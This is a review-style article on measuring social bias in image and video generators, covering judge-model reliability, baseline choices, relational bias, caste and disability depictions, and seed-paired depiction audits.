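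Judges can make large errors on individual images, even when two of them agree. For the prompt "A person driving a golf cart to help someone on a resort path", people gave the image 4.25 out of 5 for racial stereotyping, while Qwen3-VL gave it 0. Another prompt asked for a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. People rated the resulting image 0.42 for gender stereotyping, but two judges gave it 4, apparently because they treated the trophies as masculine.

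This matters when researchers use agreement between judges as a check. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) measured how naming a demographic group in the prompt changes the objects a model draws. Bias scores from three different judges correlated at 0.86 to 0.90. This suggests that random errors, which largely cancel out over many images, had little effect on the scores, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that all three judges share. A test by Chinchure and colleagues has the same limit. They estimated that their judge gave wrong answers 18% of the time, and in simulations, errors at that rate changed CAS by less than 5%. But the simulated errors were independent of each other, and a judge that regularly mistakes male nurses for women would distort the score much more.

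*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter procedure to identify the cultural values that images express, such as equality or hierarchy between a teacher and students. Three models propose visible evidence, such as a teacher leaning in to listen. Three models then check that the evidence is really in the image and supports the interpretation, and the label counts only if two of them accept it. On 60 images, the results agreed with human reviewers 84.2% of the time, compared with roughly 55% expected by chance. The procedure therefore works reasonably well but still makes many mistakes.

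Lyu and colleagues found that six image generators consistently favoured equality over hierarchy. This doesn't rule out relational bias, because a model could draw friendly, informal offices and still make the boss a man every time.

### What people from the groups shown can add

In close reading, people from the groups depicted describe what looks wrong with the images, as in Qadri and colleagues' focus groups. This produces descriptions rather than a score. It can find biases that a judge would miss, because a judge answers only the questions it is given, and few researchers would have thought to ask whether a Dalit family's Diwali looked upper-caste.

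Close reading is slow and can't show how often a problem occurs. It works well with counting if participants first identify the visual details that matter and researchers then count them in a large sample. Chakraborty and colleagues' fixed list of features, such as gaze and held objects, shows how the counting could work, although they took their categories from theory rather than from participants.

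The human ratings used to validate judge models are a poor substitute for close reading. Dai and colleagues used student volunteers from their own research group, who were not chosen for belonging to the groups shown. The study also excluded a thirteenth rater, whose scores correlated with the others' at about 0.3, below a threshold set in advance. That rater may have been careless, but a rule that removes people for disagreeing would also remove someone who recognised a stereotype that the others didn't know.

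### What should the images be compared with?

Every headcount depends on a baseline, and researchers use at least four.

**Equal shares.** OpenBias counts any departure from an even spread as bias, and Wan and Chang argue that a fair model should be equally likely to draw a man or a woman in any job. This baseline needs no outside data and doesn't treat existing inequality as a standard. But its targets depend on how the researcher divides people into groups. With BiasIG's four racial categories, each would get 25% of the images, and adding a fifth category would lower every target to 20%.

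**Real-world statistics.** Only a comparison with real-world statistics can show that a model exaggerates reality, but it is difficult to decide which population to use. BiasIG uses US labour figures for occupations and global population figures for other prompts, and describes these as practical stand-ins rather than universal targets. No statistics exist for "an attractive person". For "rich" and "poor", using global population figures would count even an accurate picture of racial inequality as discrimination.

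**Training data.** If a model's images are more skewed than the pictures it learned from, the training process or the generator must have added to the skew. If they're equally skewed, the developer should look at the data first. This comparison helps find causes, but a biased dataset isn't a standard of fairness, and outsiders can't make the comparison for most commercial models. Image search results are a rough substitute, since they and the training data both come from the web. A 2015 study that Naik and Nushi describe found that search results only slightly under-represented women, so an occupation that was 50% women would have about 45% in the results. DALL·E 2, by contrast, drew almost no women as chief executives or programmers.

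Generated images can also be compared with what the user intended. Someone making a brochure for a Lagos hospital presumably wants Nigerian doctors, whatever the demographics of US doctors. Cohen and colleagues try to approximate what people would expect by having a language model list plausible readings of the prompt, but they acknowledge that the language model may itself be biased. Intent is also hard to use as a standard of fairness because some users want the stereotype.

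Measuring association avoids part of this dispute, since a score of 0 means that a person's group makes no difference to their role. But the dispute returns if group and role are associated in the real world. Suppose women hold 80% of assistant jobs and 40% of manager jobs. A model that matched those figures would have a stereotype score of 0.40. The 0.80 in the earlier example would then be stereotype amplification even to someone who thinks the pictures should match the workplace, while a score of 0.40 would be a problem only for someone who thinks the pictures should be more equal than the workplace.

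### Labels, selected prompts and missing images

Race and gender labels for generated people record only how those people look, because there is no real person to ask. Naik and Nushi therefore write of "perceived" attributes. Luo and colleagues use two sexes because they see no reliable way to identify non-binary people from an image. They leave out Hispanic and Latino people because recognising them by sight would itself require stereotypes. This is reasonable, but it leaves BiasIG with no category for the association Bianchi and colleagues saw in Stable Diffusion between "illegal person" and Latin American immigrants. Classifiers may also recognise a woman more readily if she has long hair and make-up, in which case an audit would miss some women who don't fit the stereotype.

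Choosing prompts for their striking results can also overstate bias, because some prompts qualify partly by luck. Dai and colleagues, who had kept only prompts with stereotyped results, later retested 300 of them with new seeds. According to one judge, 86.6% of these had leaned towards the stereotype on the original seeds, but only 61.2% did on the new ones. The biases were still largely real, since only 8.7% of rejected prompts leaned that way on new seeds. MineTheGap's search also selects extreme cases, so its worst prompts would probably look somewhat less biased on a second test.

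Missing images can also distort a comparison. In Dai and colleagues' tests with neutral prompts, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, and for 44.0% of those about race. GPT Image 2 refused only 0.3%. Nano Banana 2 refused some prompts every time, including "Bangladesh's social environment toward women." It had the lowest average stereotyping score of the four models tested, but that average leaves out nearly half of the requested images about race.

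## Who is given power when several people share an image?

Relational bias appears only when an image contains more than one person, and even very large audits can leave such images out. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues had five models illustrate 3,217 prompts about everyday life, and found women mostly in scenes of care and men mostly in technical or physical work. Before counting, they discarded every image that showed people of different genders together, so that each of the remaining 2.3 million images could be labelled either male or female. This also removed every image in which a man could give orders to a woman, or a woman to a man.

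### Managers and assistants in DALL·E 3

Wan and Chang designed the Paired Stereotype Test for images of two people, which such audits leave out. They tried it on DALL·E 3, OpenAI's main image model at the time, and released the first results in February 2024, so the scores are now dated. They chose 20 jobs that people associate with men, such as sheriff and CEO, and 20 that people associate with women, such as nurse and secretary. Some prompts asked for one worker, while others asked for two, one from each list, with one on the left and the other on the right. Human annotators recorded whether each person looked masculine or feminine.

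The paper gives two totals for its prompts, 1,952 and 944, but only 1,952 matches its description of how they were built. Pairing 20 jobs from each list in both left-right orders gives 800 prompts about occupations. A second set covers organisational power, for example an accounting manager beside an accounting assistant. It combines 36 jobs with four high-ranking roles, four low-ranking roles and two orders, which gives another 1,152 prompts. Wan and Chang couldn't afford to run the whole second set, so they sampled 216 images from it. The paired results therefore come from 1,016 images.

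A stereotype score of zero means that men and women are equally likely to fill each kind of role. The scores here are multiplied by 100. Readers can also infer from them how many women DALL·E 3 drew in each kind of role.

| | One person per image | Two people per image |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation score | 10.0 | 47.4 |
| Women in female-typed jobs | 75% | 73% |
| Women in male-typed jobs | 65% | 25% |
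| Organisational-power score | 4.6 | 19.0 |
| Women in low-ranking roles | 69% | 59% |
| Women in high-ranking roles | 64% | 40% |

Almost all the change in the occupation score came from the male-typed jobs. DALL·E 3 drew construction workers as women all three times when they were alone, but only 15% of the time when they were beside someone in a female-typed job.

Counting the men and women in the images would not have revealed this bias. Women made up about 49% of the people in the occupational pairs, which is closer to an equal split than the 70% in the single portraits. One possible explanation is that a picture of two people can include a woman as the assistant, which fits the stereotype, while a single portrait of a CEO can include a woman only as the CEO.

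Whether the pairs were unfair depends on the baseline. Wan and Chang compare them with an equal split, and by that standard the bias is large. But in the US labour statistics they list for nearly all of the jobs, women hold on average about a quarter of the male-typed jobs and about three quarters of the female-typed ones, almost the same shares as in the paired images. DALL·E 3's pairs were therefore roughly as segregated by gender as American workplaces, while its single portraits were much less so. The test shows that balance in portraits doesn't carry over to scenes with two people, but it isn't evidence that the model amplifies stereotypes.

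The result for organisational power is less certain than the result for occupations. The gap between 4.6 and 19.0 is about one and a half times the typical sampling error for 216 images in each condition, so it could be due to chance. The gap for occupations is nearly four times the sampling error.

In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Wan and Chang report that over 74% of the images showed occupational bias. The scores imply that both people matched the stereotype in at most 72.5% of the images, so the 74% must include images in which only one of them did. A model that chose each person's gender at random with equal odds would produce at least one match in 75% of pairs. The stereotype score is more informative because it subtracts the people who contradict the stereotype.

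The test also covers only one model. Wan and Chang tried Stable Diffusion 2 as well, but it usually failed to draw two distinct people in the requested roles.

### Victims and bystanders in newer models

Newer models can draw more complicated scenes, so researchers can study what people in the images do for each other as well as what jobs they have. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-Image-1.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Qwen-Image-2. The prompts described six emergencies, including a drowning, a fall on a subway platform and an apartment fire, and each asked for the visible reaction of a nearby person. Three judge models then labelled the person in danger and the nearest bystander by majority vote. On a sample of 400 images, the judges' behaviour labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

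The first set of prompts described neither person. Men were 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders, which doesn't fit the familiar picture of a man rescuing a woman. The skew toward men was larger than in calm versions of the same scenes, so danger itself seems to have made the models draw more men.

People with light skin were 43% of the bystanders but 27% of the people in danger, while people with dark skin were under 7% of each group. A count of everyone in the images would not have shown the gap in light skin between the two roles. Smoke, water and poor light could explain part of that gap by making the skin of the person in danger look darker.

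For the second set, Tang and colleagues specified the bystander's gender, age or skin tone and measured how often that person helped. They counted only visible help, such as reaching for the victim, using rescue equipment or making a phone call. Male bystanders helped in 61.5% of images and female bystanders in 55.6%, and the difference was largest for direct physical action. The design allows only about 420 images per group, so the six-point gap could be due to chance.

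Some differences went against common stereotypes. Bystanders with dark skin helped slightly more often (66.9%) than those with light skin (62.8%). Older bystanders helped more often (64.9%) than young ones (55.6%), and this gap is less likely to be due to chance than the skin-tone gap. In the paper's text, middle-aged people are the most likely of the three age groups to help, but in its table, older people have the highest rate.

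Overall, the models were much more skewed in whom they put in each role than in how they showed people behaving once the prompt had fixed their group. Only 3% of the nearest bystanders were older people when the prompt left age open, yet when the prompt made the nearest bystander older, that person helped more often than a young or middle-aged one did. Users who ask for a rescue will therefore rarely see an older rescuer unless they specify one, in which case the older person will probably help.

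### Who fails in a storyboard or comic?

A model has to specify more about its characters when it depicts a story. Park and colleagues compared photos, storyboards and comics using prompts that describe two people without saying who did what. In one prompt, a grandson and his grandfather are outside a Walmart, trying to book a taxi through an app. One of them struggles with the app and ignores the other's advice. An image can give this role to the grandfather, which fits the stereotype, give it to the grandson, which contradicts the stereotype, or leave it unclear who has the role.

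The researchers used 70 prompts in English and 70 in Korean, covering age, disability, gender, physical appearance, race and nationality, religion, and socioeconomic status. They labelled the images by hand because a judge model agreed with their labels only 69.5% of the time for the proprietary models. Judging who is to blame in a picture is evidently harder for such a model than identifying someone's gender.

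The proprietary models' storyboards were biased more often than their photos, and their comics were biased most often. Park and colleagues attribute this to what each format has to show. A photo captures one moment, so it can show two people just standing next to each other. A storyboard has to arrange events in order, and a comic adds speech bubbles and narration, so the model has to assign someone the role of struggling with the app. On this view, the associations are already present when the model makes a photo, but they are less likely to appear in it.

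The detailed results support this explanation, but they also change what the rise means. The table below averages the figures across the four proprietary models and both languages, and these averages differ slightly from the paper's headline figures.

| Format | Fits the stereotype | Contradicts it | Leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 26% | 11% | 62% |
| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% |

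Comics rarely left it unclear who had power, so images that fitted the stereotype and images that contradicted it both became more common, with the contradictions growing faster. Among the images where it was clear who had power, about 70% of photos fitted the stereotype, compared with 59% of storyboards and 54% of comics. GPT Image 2's English comics contradicted the stereotype slightly more often than they fitted it.

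Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats, particularly comics, "amplify stereotypical interpretations". A hundred comics do contain more stereotypes than a hundred photos. But when the models had to choose, they were no more likely to choose the stereotype in comics than in photos. If anything, they were less likely to, perhaps because the company's safety training affects stories more than photos. Some comics seemed to reject the stereotype openly, in the narration or in a moral at the end. In one, an unfriendly Christian made up with a Buddhist neighbour.

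Across the three formats, the proprietary models' biased share was also 7.2 points higher for Korean prompts than for English ones, although some of the prompts weren't direct translations of each other.

A low bias rate can mislead. Two older open models, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, produced hardly any biased images, but 93.6% of their images were neutral, mostly because the models failed to draw the people and events in the prompt. For example, an image that doesn't show who is struggling with the app can't show bias by giving that role to the grandfather.

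Even an image that contradicts the stereotype can preserve a difference in status. In another prompt, a truck driver and an optometrist both agree to raise money for their church, and one of them turns out to be useless. When it was the truck driver, the stories showed confusion and incompetence. When it was the optometrist, the optometrist failed because of a busy schedule or heavy workload. The optometrist story counts as contradicting the stereotype because the person with the prestigious job fails, but the optometrist gets an excuse that the truck driver doesn't.

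The researchers found a similar contrast between a blind person and a female nurse. When the blind person depended on others, the help was physical and practical, while the nurse's dependence was emotional or involved relying on a man. These observations come from reading the stories, and the paper doesn't count how often each explanation occurred. They suggest that a model could divide success and failure evenly between two groups and still portray failure as a personal flaw in only one of them.

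Sound can have the same effect. In a small follow-up with 24 videos, Google's Veo 3.1 added canned laughter after the truck driver failed.

### Who eats, prays and cleans where?

The tests so far define in advance which role has power or which outcome is a failure. In many societies, rank also shows in smaller things, such as where people sit. Singh and colleagues cite the anthropologist Adrian Mayer, who described ceremonies in central India where upper-caste people sat on chairs within the grounds of the house while lower-caste people often sat outside and worked. A picture could reproduce this arrangement without any mention of caste.

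To look for such details, Singh and colleagues compiled 16 Indian names. Four had surnames associated with upper castes, four had surnames associated with lower castes, four had surnames that occur in both, and four had no surname. The list included Muslim and Christian names because caste exists in those communities too. The paper replaces all the names with codes, since publishing them could expose real people to discrimination.

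In December 2025 the researchers entered the names into prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, one of Google's image models. The prompts covered six everyday activities: eating, studying, working, worshipping, living in a neighbourhood and living abroad. For each activity, the researchers used one prompt to generate each person alone, which gave 16 images, and two prompts to generate every possible pair, which gave 120 images each. The total was 256 images per activity and 1,536 overall.

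The team interpreted the images using critical discourse analysis, which studies how words and pictures make inequality seem natural. The first author wrote notes on a subset of the images, recording how each person looked, what they were doing, who else was present and where they were. The team then discussed the notes and grouped them into themes.

Work and surroundings differed most visibly. When prompted for a person in a neighbourhood, the model showed a person with an upper-caste name smiling in clean clothes on a tidy street with flowers. It showed a person with a lower-caste name in worn clothes, with a broom, on a dirty street. Two other prompts, each pairing the same lower-caste person with a different partner, asked for people at work and did not mention caste. The lower-caste person was cleaning in both images, and a banner in one read "Bhangi Colony", which marks the area as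 home to a particular lower-caste community.

In images of meals, the researchers describe an upper-caste woman eating alone in a clean home. Her lower-caste partner ate in a village shack in one image and outside a restaurant in another. When her partner was an upper-caste Muslim, the two shared a table. A relational theory of caste predicts this sort of difference.

One prompt about worship required one person to lead the prayer. In the examples Singh and colleagues discuss, an upper-caste person led in one image and a person without a surname led in another, while the partner sat to the side. Two other images, which included a lower-caste person, showed a small village or street temple instead of a large one, with poorer-looking people in the background. The names in the paper's text and captions don't match for some of these images, so readers can't fully check the pattern.

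Settings for study also differed. An upper-caste woman had a table and an electronic device in a library, while her partner, who had no surname, sat on a bench in a partly open classroom. Other people without surnames fared better, including one in what looked like a college classroom. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model ranks everyone, even when a name doesn't reveal a caste. They also noticed Hindu deities in the background of homes, schools and workplaces, although the prompts hadn't asked for anything religious there.

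### What can a close reading of images establish?

An audit like this can show, with a single image of a "Bhangi Colony" banner, that a widely available model produces caste-coded scenes from prompts that never mention caste. The audit also identifies details that few outsiders would notice, such as the size of the temple. Four of the six researchers grew up in India or Bangladesh. Two of them describe family gatherings where one sat with everybody else and the other often had to use a spot set aside for people of a particular caste.

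The paper can't show how often the model produces such scenes. It doesn't report, for example, how many lower-caste people were shown leading a prayer or studying in a library. It gives no rates, the notes cover only some of the images, and the printed examples are the ones that best illustrate the themes.

The wording of the prompts may also have caused some of the separation. One meal prompt asked for two people "eating their respective food" and told the model to give each a type of food from a traditional Hindu classification linked to ideas of purity. Placing the two people apart is a reasonable way to draw "respective" meals, and the classification lends itself to ranking. The two upper-caste people shared a table, which suggests that the names also mattered, but with only one image per pair, that difference could be due to chance.

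In the results for people without surnames, Singh and colleagues treat both a fruit basket and a college classroom as signs that the model ranks people by comparing them. But random variation between images would produce the same mixture, and the paper doesn't specify a result that would have counted against its interpretation. One person was shown cleaning regardless of who was beside them, which fits a simpler account in which the model links the name alone to the job. Both accounts could be partly right if some names fix a person's role and others let it depend on the partner.

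The existing images could provide a rough test. Four upper-caste and four lower-caste names make 16 mixed pairs, and each pair has one image for the prompt in which somebody leads the prayer. If caste made no difference, the upper-caste person would lead in about eight of these images, and in 13 or more only about 1% of the time. Testing whether a partner changes how someone appears would take more images, perhaps 50 seeds for each pair.

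## How are people shown once the prompt has named who they are?

POSE, a November 2026 audit by Chakraborty and colleagues, measures depiction bias by changing a single word of the prompt. In one example from the audit, a female veterinarian poses for the camera while her male counterpart examines the dog.

### Two images from one seed

The prompts had the form "A realistic photograph of a woman working as", followed by a job. The researchers ran each prompt, swapped "woman" for "man" and ran it again from the same seed, so the changed word is the only possible cause of a difference between the two images. But a new word can also change a picture in ways that mean nothing, such as moving a lamp, so the audit averages over 50 seeds for each job. The definition of depiction bias is this average:

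βₚ = E[φ(wₛ) − φ(mₛ)]

Here wₛ and mₛ are the images of a woman and a man in job p generated from seed s. The function φ turns an image into a list of visual facts that the prompt leaves open, such as gaze, pose, held objects, expression and clothing, and E is the average over seeds. The list excludes long hair, beards and make-up, which the researchers treat as signs of the gender the user asked for. Excluding make-up is debatable, since many women work without it.

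Some of the gap might have nothing to do with the job. To separate the two parts, Chakraborty and colleagues also generated plain portraits of "a man" and "a woman", which give a gap β₀:

βₚ = β₀ + (βₚ − β₀)

β₀ is the gender-only part and the term in brackets is the role-specific part. Suppose women look at the camera in 60% of firefighter images and men in 30%, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the gap in plain portraits is 5 points, the job accounts for the other 25.

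Earlier audits looked for cues that researchers had chosen beforehand. For example, *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts for women and men on a set list of attributes. POSE instead builds its list from the images. The vision-language model Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the gender-blind descriptions, and software grouped phrases from them into 533 to 599 features for each generator. Gemini then checked every image for each relevant feature.

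The researchers combine these features into a score called individual stereotype congruence (ISC), which measures how closely an image resembles the way the same generator shows women, as opposed to men, in the other 19 jobs. They then average the difference between the woman's score and the man's in each pair, and divide it by the typical spread of those differences. For pose, gaze, framing and objects, the result was 0.42 for Stable Diffusion 2.0, 0.56 for FLUX.1-dev, 0.61 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.83 for PixArt-Σ. If the differences follow a bell curve, the woman's image was more stereotypically feminine than the man's in roughly 66% of pairs for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 80% for PixArt-Σ. Pairs of unrelated images of the same gender scored zero, as expected.

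Opposite gaps can cancel out in ISC, so a generator that reversed half of the stereotypes would look unbiased. The audit therefore also adds up the sizes of the role-specific gaps, regardless of direction.

### Men at work and women on show

All four generators showed women less often than men doing a task or looking down at their work. Women were more often idle, posing or framed as in a portrait. Men were more often shown with the tools of the job, such as a hose, mop or gavel, and with watches and glasses that nothing in the prompt called for. Women smiled more. In FLUX.1-dev's images, the share of pairs in which only the woman smiled was 34 percentage points higher than the share in which only the man did.

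The 20 jobs ranged from electrician, where 2.9% of US workers are women, to hairdresser, where 92.1% are. The gap in pose and activity tended to be larger in jobs with fewer women, but it rarely reversed in jobs with many women. PixArt-Σ drew the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 jobs. The ranking of jobs by size of gap differed between generators, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.45, so one generator's result for a particular job is weak evidence about that job in another generator.

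Age was the most consistent difference. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of job and generator. The average gap ranged from 1.8 years in one generator to 9.1 years in PixArt-Σ. The gap was wider for better-paid jobs in the other three generators, but it had no link to pay in PixArt-Σ, where the largest gap, 23.7 years, was for janitors.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the role creates the gap in posture, because the gap was absent from plain portraits. For activity, the comparison partly guarantees this result, since neither person in a plain portrait has any work to do. The result for head position is more informative, because people can lower their heads in any portrait. Smiles, jewellery and age differed between men and women with or without a job, so these differences come at least partly from gender alone. Bare shoulders were much more common on women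 in portraits, but the difference vanished once both people wore work clothes.

The direction of these gaps is better established than their size. In 200 pairs from Stable Diffusion 3.5, women were less likely than men to be performing a task, by 6 percentage points in Gemini's ratings and 19 in Claude Sonnet 5.5's. The two models' ratings matched on the direction of every main gap, and separate software that located wrists and objects broadly supported the finding about tools. But no human rated the images, and the audit covers only four open generators, one prompt wording and two genders. It doesn't show how large the gap is in products such as GPT-Image-2.6.

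### Smiles and tilted heads on commercial platforms

*Smiling Women Pitching Down* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,300 images that DALL·E 2, a commercial system, generated for 153 occupations. More women than men smiled and had their heads pitched downward, especially in occupations where most workers are women. These differences were larger than in Google Images results.

That seems to conflict with POSE, in which men were the ones looking down and the posture gap was widest where women are rare. The two studies probably detected different things. A lowered head can mean deference, as Goffman argued, but someone mopping a floor also looks down. An audit that records only head angle can't separate the two, whereas POSE also records what the person is looking at. Sun and colleagues also inferred gender from the finished images. DALL·E 2 drew women mostly in some jobs and men mostly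 in others, so a comparison across all the images mixes the effects of gender and job.

The same problem affects *The Digital Mirror* (2025), an audit of job images from two generators, DALL·E 3 and Ideogram. It reports that 66.7% of women and 27.6% of men smiled in DALL·E 3's images, compared with 74.5% and 33.3% in Ideogram's. Only 192 of the 602 pictures featured women. If those women were mostly in caring jobs, where a smile is more expected, the job could explain part of the gap.

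Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by naming the gender and leaving out the job, so in POSE's terms they measured the gender-only part. In March and April 2025 they generated 768 images with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and the Stable Diffusion model SDXL from the prompts "color portrait photograph of a man" and "color portrait photograph of a woman".

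The researchers had planned to count smiles, but everyone in DALL·E 3's portraits smiled, as did 97% of the people in SDXL's, while people in Midjourney's almost never did. So they measured how far the lips curved instead. Women in the DALL·E 3 and SDXL images smiled more broadly, with an average curve of 16.6 degrees against 14.0 for men. Every man smiled in DALL·E 3's portraits, but only about a quarter of men did in its job images, which suggests that the word "portrait" makes the model more likely to produce a smile.

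Weinmann and colleagues also measured sideways head tilt, which psychologists associate with low dominance, and how much of the image the face filled. On average, women tilted their heads 7.7 degrees and men 5.6. Men's faces filled 13% of the image and women's 10%. DALL·E 3 showed both gaps clearly. SDXL showed a slight gap in tilt and none in face size, while Midjourney showed a gap only in face size. Web-trained models therefore do not inevitably produce stereotyped portraits.

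In another part of the study, where the prompts left gender open, SDXL drew women in 56 of 64 images of "a person" and in none of 64 images of "a competent person". Weinmann and colleagues suggest that "a person" may produce mostly women because of companies' efforts to reduce bias. If so, those efforts changed the default without weakening the link between men and competence.

### Nationality and sexualised images

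The large audits of depiction by nationality, caste and disability change the group named in the prompt and compare whole sets of images. Because they don't pair images by seed, they need more images to rule out chance.

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, studied whom Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 model, depicts when prompted for "a person". The results were most similar to images of men and of people from Europe and North America. While generating 50 front-facing photos for each of 136 prompts, the researchers noticed by accident that the model's safety filter was replacing images of women from some countries with black squares. They then ran the remaining images through a classifier that estimates how likely a picture is to be sexually explicit.

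The average score was 0.77 for "a woman from Venezuela", 0.73 for Colombia, 0.63 for Peru and 0.62 for Mexico, compared with 0.32 for the United States and 0.16 for the United Kingdom. Prompts for men averaged 0.04. The prompts asked only for a front-facing photo, but images of Latin American women often emphasised breasts and hips, while those of European and American women were mostly headshots. The filter had already blocked 17 of the 150 images for Venezuela, Colombia and Peru, so the true scores for those countries were probably higher.

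The paper's title refers to women of colour in general, but the scores show a strong pattern only for Latin American women. Women from Ethiopia (0.14) and Japan (0.13) scored below British women. Egypt is among the nationalities the paper lists as sexualised, but Egyptian women scored 0.28, lower than American women. Indian women scored 0.39, only slightly higher than American women. The exact values may also be unreliable, because Colombia's averages for "sexy" and "neutral" add up to 1.24, when the classifier's probabilities for an image should add up to 1.

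Ghosh and Caliskan also measured how much the images for each country varied. Images of people from the United States varied at least ten times as much as images of people from Egypt, Bangladesh or Ethiopia, and the same was true for Britain and Germany. A user who names Egypt, Bangladesh or Ethiopia therefore gets much the same person each time. Some of this gap may come from CLIP, which they used to measure variation and which may detect less variety among faces that were rare in its training data.

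### Caste labels

*Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, 2024) used the same model and a similar method, with 100 images for each of 18 prompts. Nine prompts asked for a front-facing image of a person from India. One of these had no caste label, two used "high-caste" or "low-caste", and six each used a specific label. The other nine prompts were the same but added "at work".

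The images for "a person from India" were much more similar to those for a high-caste person (CLIP similarity 0.77) than to those for a Dalit (0.37). The model had apparently learned high-caste people as the default for India. Prompts for low-caste people and Shudras, the traditional labouring caste, often produced shirtless people in front of fields or mud houses.

For "a Dalit person", 81% of the images showed large groups, apparently at a protest or march, although the prompt asked for one person. The same share featured blue, the colour of Dalit political movements. This is probably because captions rarely mention caste unless it is the subject of the picture. For example, the word "Dalit" will appear in the caption of a news photo of a Dalit rally, but probably not in the caption of a photo of a Dalit doctor seeing patients.

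When the prompt added "at work", most people with no caste label or a high-caste label sat at a desk or on a chair, typing or writing. People with any of the four oppressed-caste labels laid bricks, carried wood or swept streets, and none had a laptop or notebook.

These images date from January 2024, but newer systems have similar problems. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, exhibited caste bias. According to *Why AI caste bias is more dangerous than you think*, a blog post about the investigation, three of Sora's first ten images for "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals. Ten images are too few to establish a rate, and there is no sensible way to depict "a Dalit behaviour", but no reading of the phrase calls for an animal. Singh and colleagues later audited a Gemini model with prompts that used names instead of caste labels, and the model also produced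 a lower-caste person with a broom.

### Disability and the wheelchair

*Disability Representations* (2024) concludes that image generators showed disabled people as old, sad and in a wheelchair. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which people with a range of disabilities reviewed generated images and complained that most showed wheelchair users who looked sad or lonely. In another evaluation, participants helped write the prompts, but the images still showed mostly white people and were inaccurate or tokenistic.

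In the largest retest, *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) generated 119,680 images with 17 models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1-mini. They started from prompts such as "Photo of a person reading a book" and added one of seven labels, among them "disabled", "blind", "deaf" and "mobility impaired". Software then cropped each image to the main person and sorted the crops into ten clusters of similar pictures.

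Wheelchairs were the most common feature of two clusters. The published shares imply that these clusters together held about 73% of the "disabled" images and 81% of the "mobility impaired" ones. One cluster showed mainly men in public places and the other mainly women at home or in social settings, so disability and gender stereotypes appeared together. The ages of the people shown changed even more. Older white women appeared 11 times as often when the prompt included "disabled" as when it didn't, and young white women less than a third as often.

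Sora added a further stereotype. Futurism, citing a test by *Wired*, reported that every video for "a disabled person" showed a wheelchair user who stayed in one place.

Lichtenberg and colleagues also used CLIP to score the images for warmth and competence, which psychologists find are the two main dimensions on which people judge social groups. Images for "disabled" and "mobility impaired" scored lower on both than images with no disability. Giving the person a setting or something to do raised the scores, and activities raised competence most. No disabled people checked the results, and the scores are weaker evidence than the counts because CLIP may itself associate a wheelchair with words such as "lazy" or "ignorant", whatever the person in it is doing.

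The study also found a problem with CLIP, which developers often use to check how well an image matches its prompt. The wheelchair clusters and a cluster full of blindfolds got some of the highest match scores, while images of people with sensory disabilities studying or playing sport scored lower. A developer who chose models or training images by these scores would therefore favour stereotyped images.

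### Could some of the differences be realistic?

Someone could object that these images show the world as it is. Women smile more than men in photographs, many Dalits do poorly paid manual work, and disability is more common in old age.

Comparing prompts that differ only in the person's gender helps answer one form of the objection that generators only reflect reality. The share of engineers who are women can't explain why a generator shows a woman engineer posing when the prompt asked for a woman engineer at work. Women and men in the same job use the same tools, so if a generator regularly shows the man with the tools and the woman without them, it is reproducing a difference in how pictures show men and women at work.

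The design compares the generator only with itself, so it can't show whether a gap is larger than the real one. This matters for smiling, where Weinmann and colleagues cite evidence of a real gap. One study found that women consistently smiled more in a century of American yearbook photos, and a review found that the difference is larger when people know they are being watched. A generator that reproduced this gap exactly would still show depiction bias under POSE's definition. Sun and colleagues compared DALL·E 2 with Google Images, and their results suggest that it exaggerated what people could already find online.

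Some age gaps may also reflect reality, since women may be younger on average in professions they entered in large numbers only recently. POSE compares its age gaps with wages, not with workers' actual ages. A two-year gap among lawyers could be realistic, but a gap of almost 24 years among janitors is very unlikely to be.

Stable Diffusion made people from oppressed castes look poorer than they are in reality. Ghosh accepts that most of them live in rural areas and many work in farming, but in 800 images whose prompts named these castes, not one person wore a collared shirt or showed any other visible sign of affluence. MIT Technology Review notes that many Dalits have become doctors, civil servants and scholars. When the prompt named no caste, the model made Indians look richer than they are. The typical "person from India, at work" sat at a desk, though more than half of India's workers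 are in agriculture, according to the census figures Ghosh cites.

Lichtenberg and colleagues cite US data in which 28.7% of adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. Fewer than half of disabled adults therefore have a mobility impairment, and many of those don't use a wheelchair, so showing wheelchairs in about three quarters of pictures of disabled people would greatly exaggerate how common they are.

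A better defence of the wheelchair is that many disabilities are invisible, so a picture needs some sign that it matches the prompt. On this view, the wheelchair is like the long hair that POSE leaves out of its comparison. But a hearing aid or a white cane would also be a sign, and the need for a sign doesn't explain why the models show disabled people as old or at home, or why they put blindfolds on blind people.

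## Do such images change how viewers judge people?

Finding out whether images change how viewers judge real people takes an experiment, in which researchers show different images to different people and compare their answers. An audit can find representational harm in a set of images, but it doesn't measure how viewers respond to them. The best-known experiments used pictures from web search. The main ones with generated images date from 2024 or later, and their results are more mixed.

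### Hiring a peruker

*Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) tested whether search results affect hiring choices. The researchers picked four jobs that most Americans know nothing about: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (a wig-maker). For each job, 130 US participants saw what looked like a page of Google Images results. On some pages 90% of the people were men, and on others half were. These ratios matched what Google returned for the word "person" in countries with high and low gender inequality, such as Turkey and Iceland respectively.

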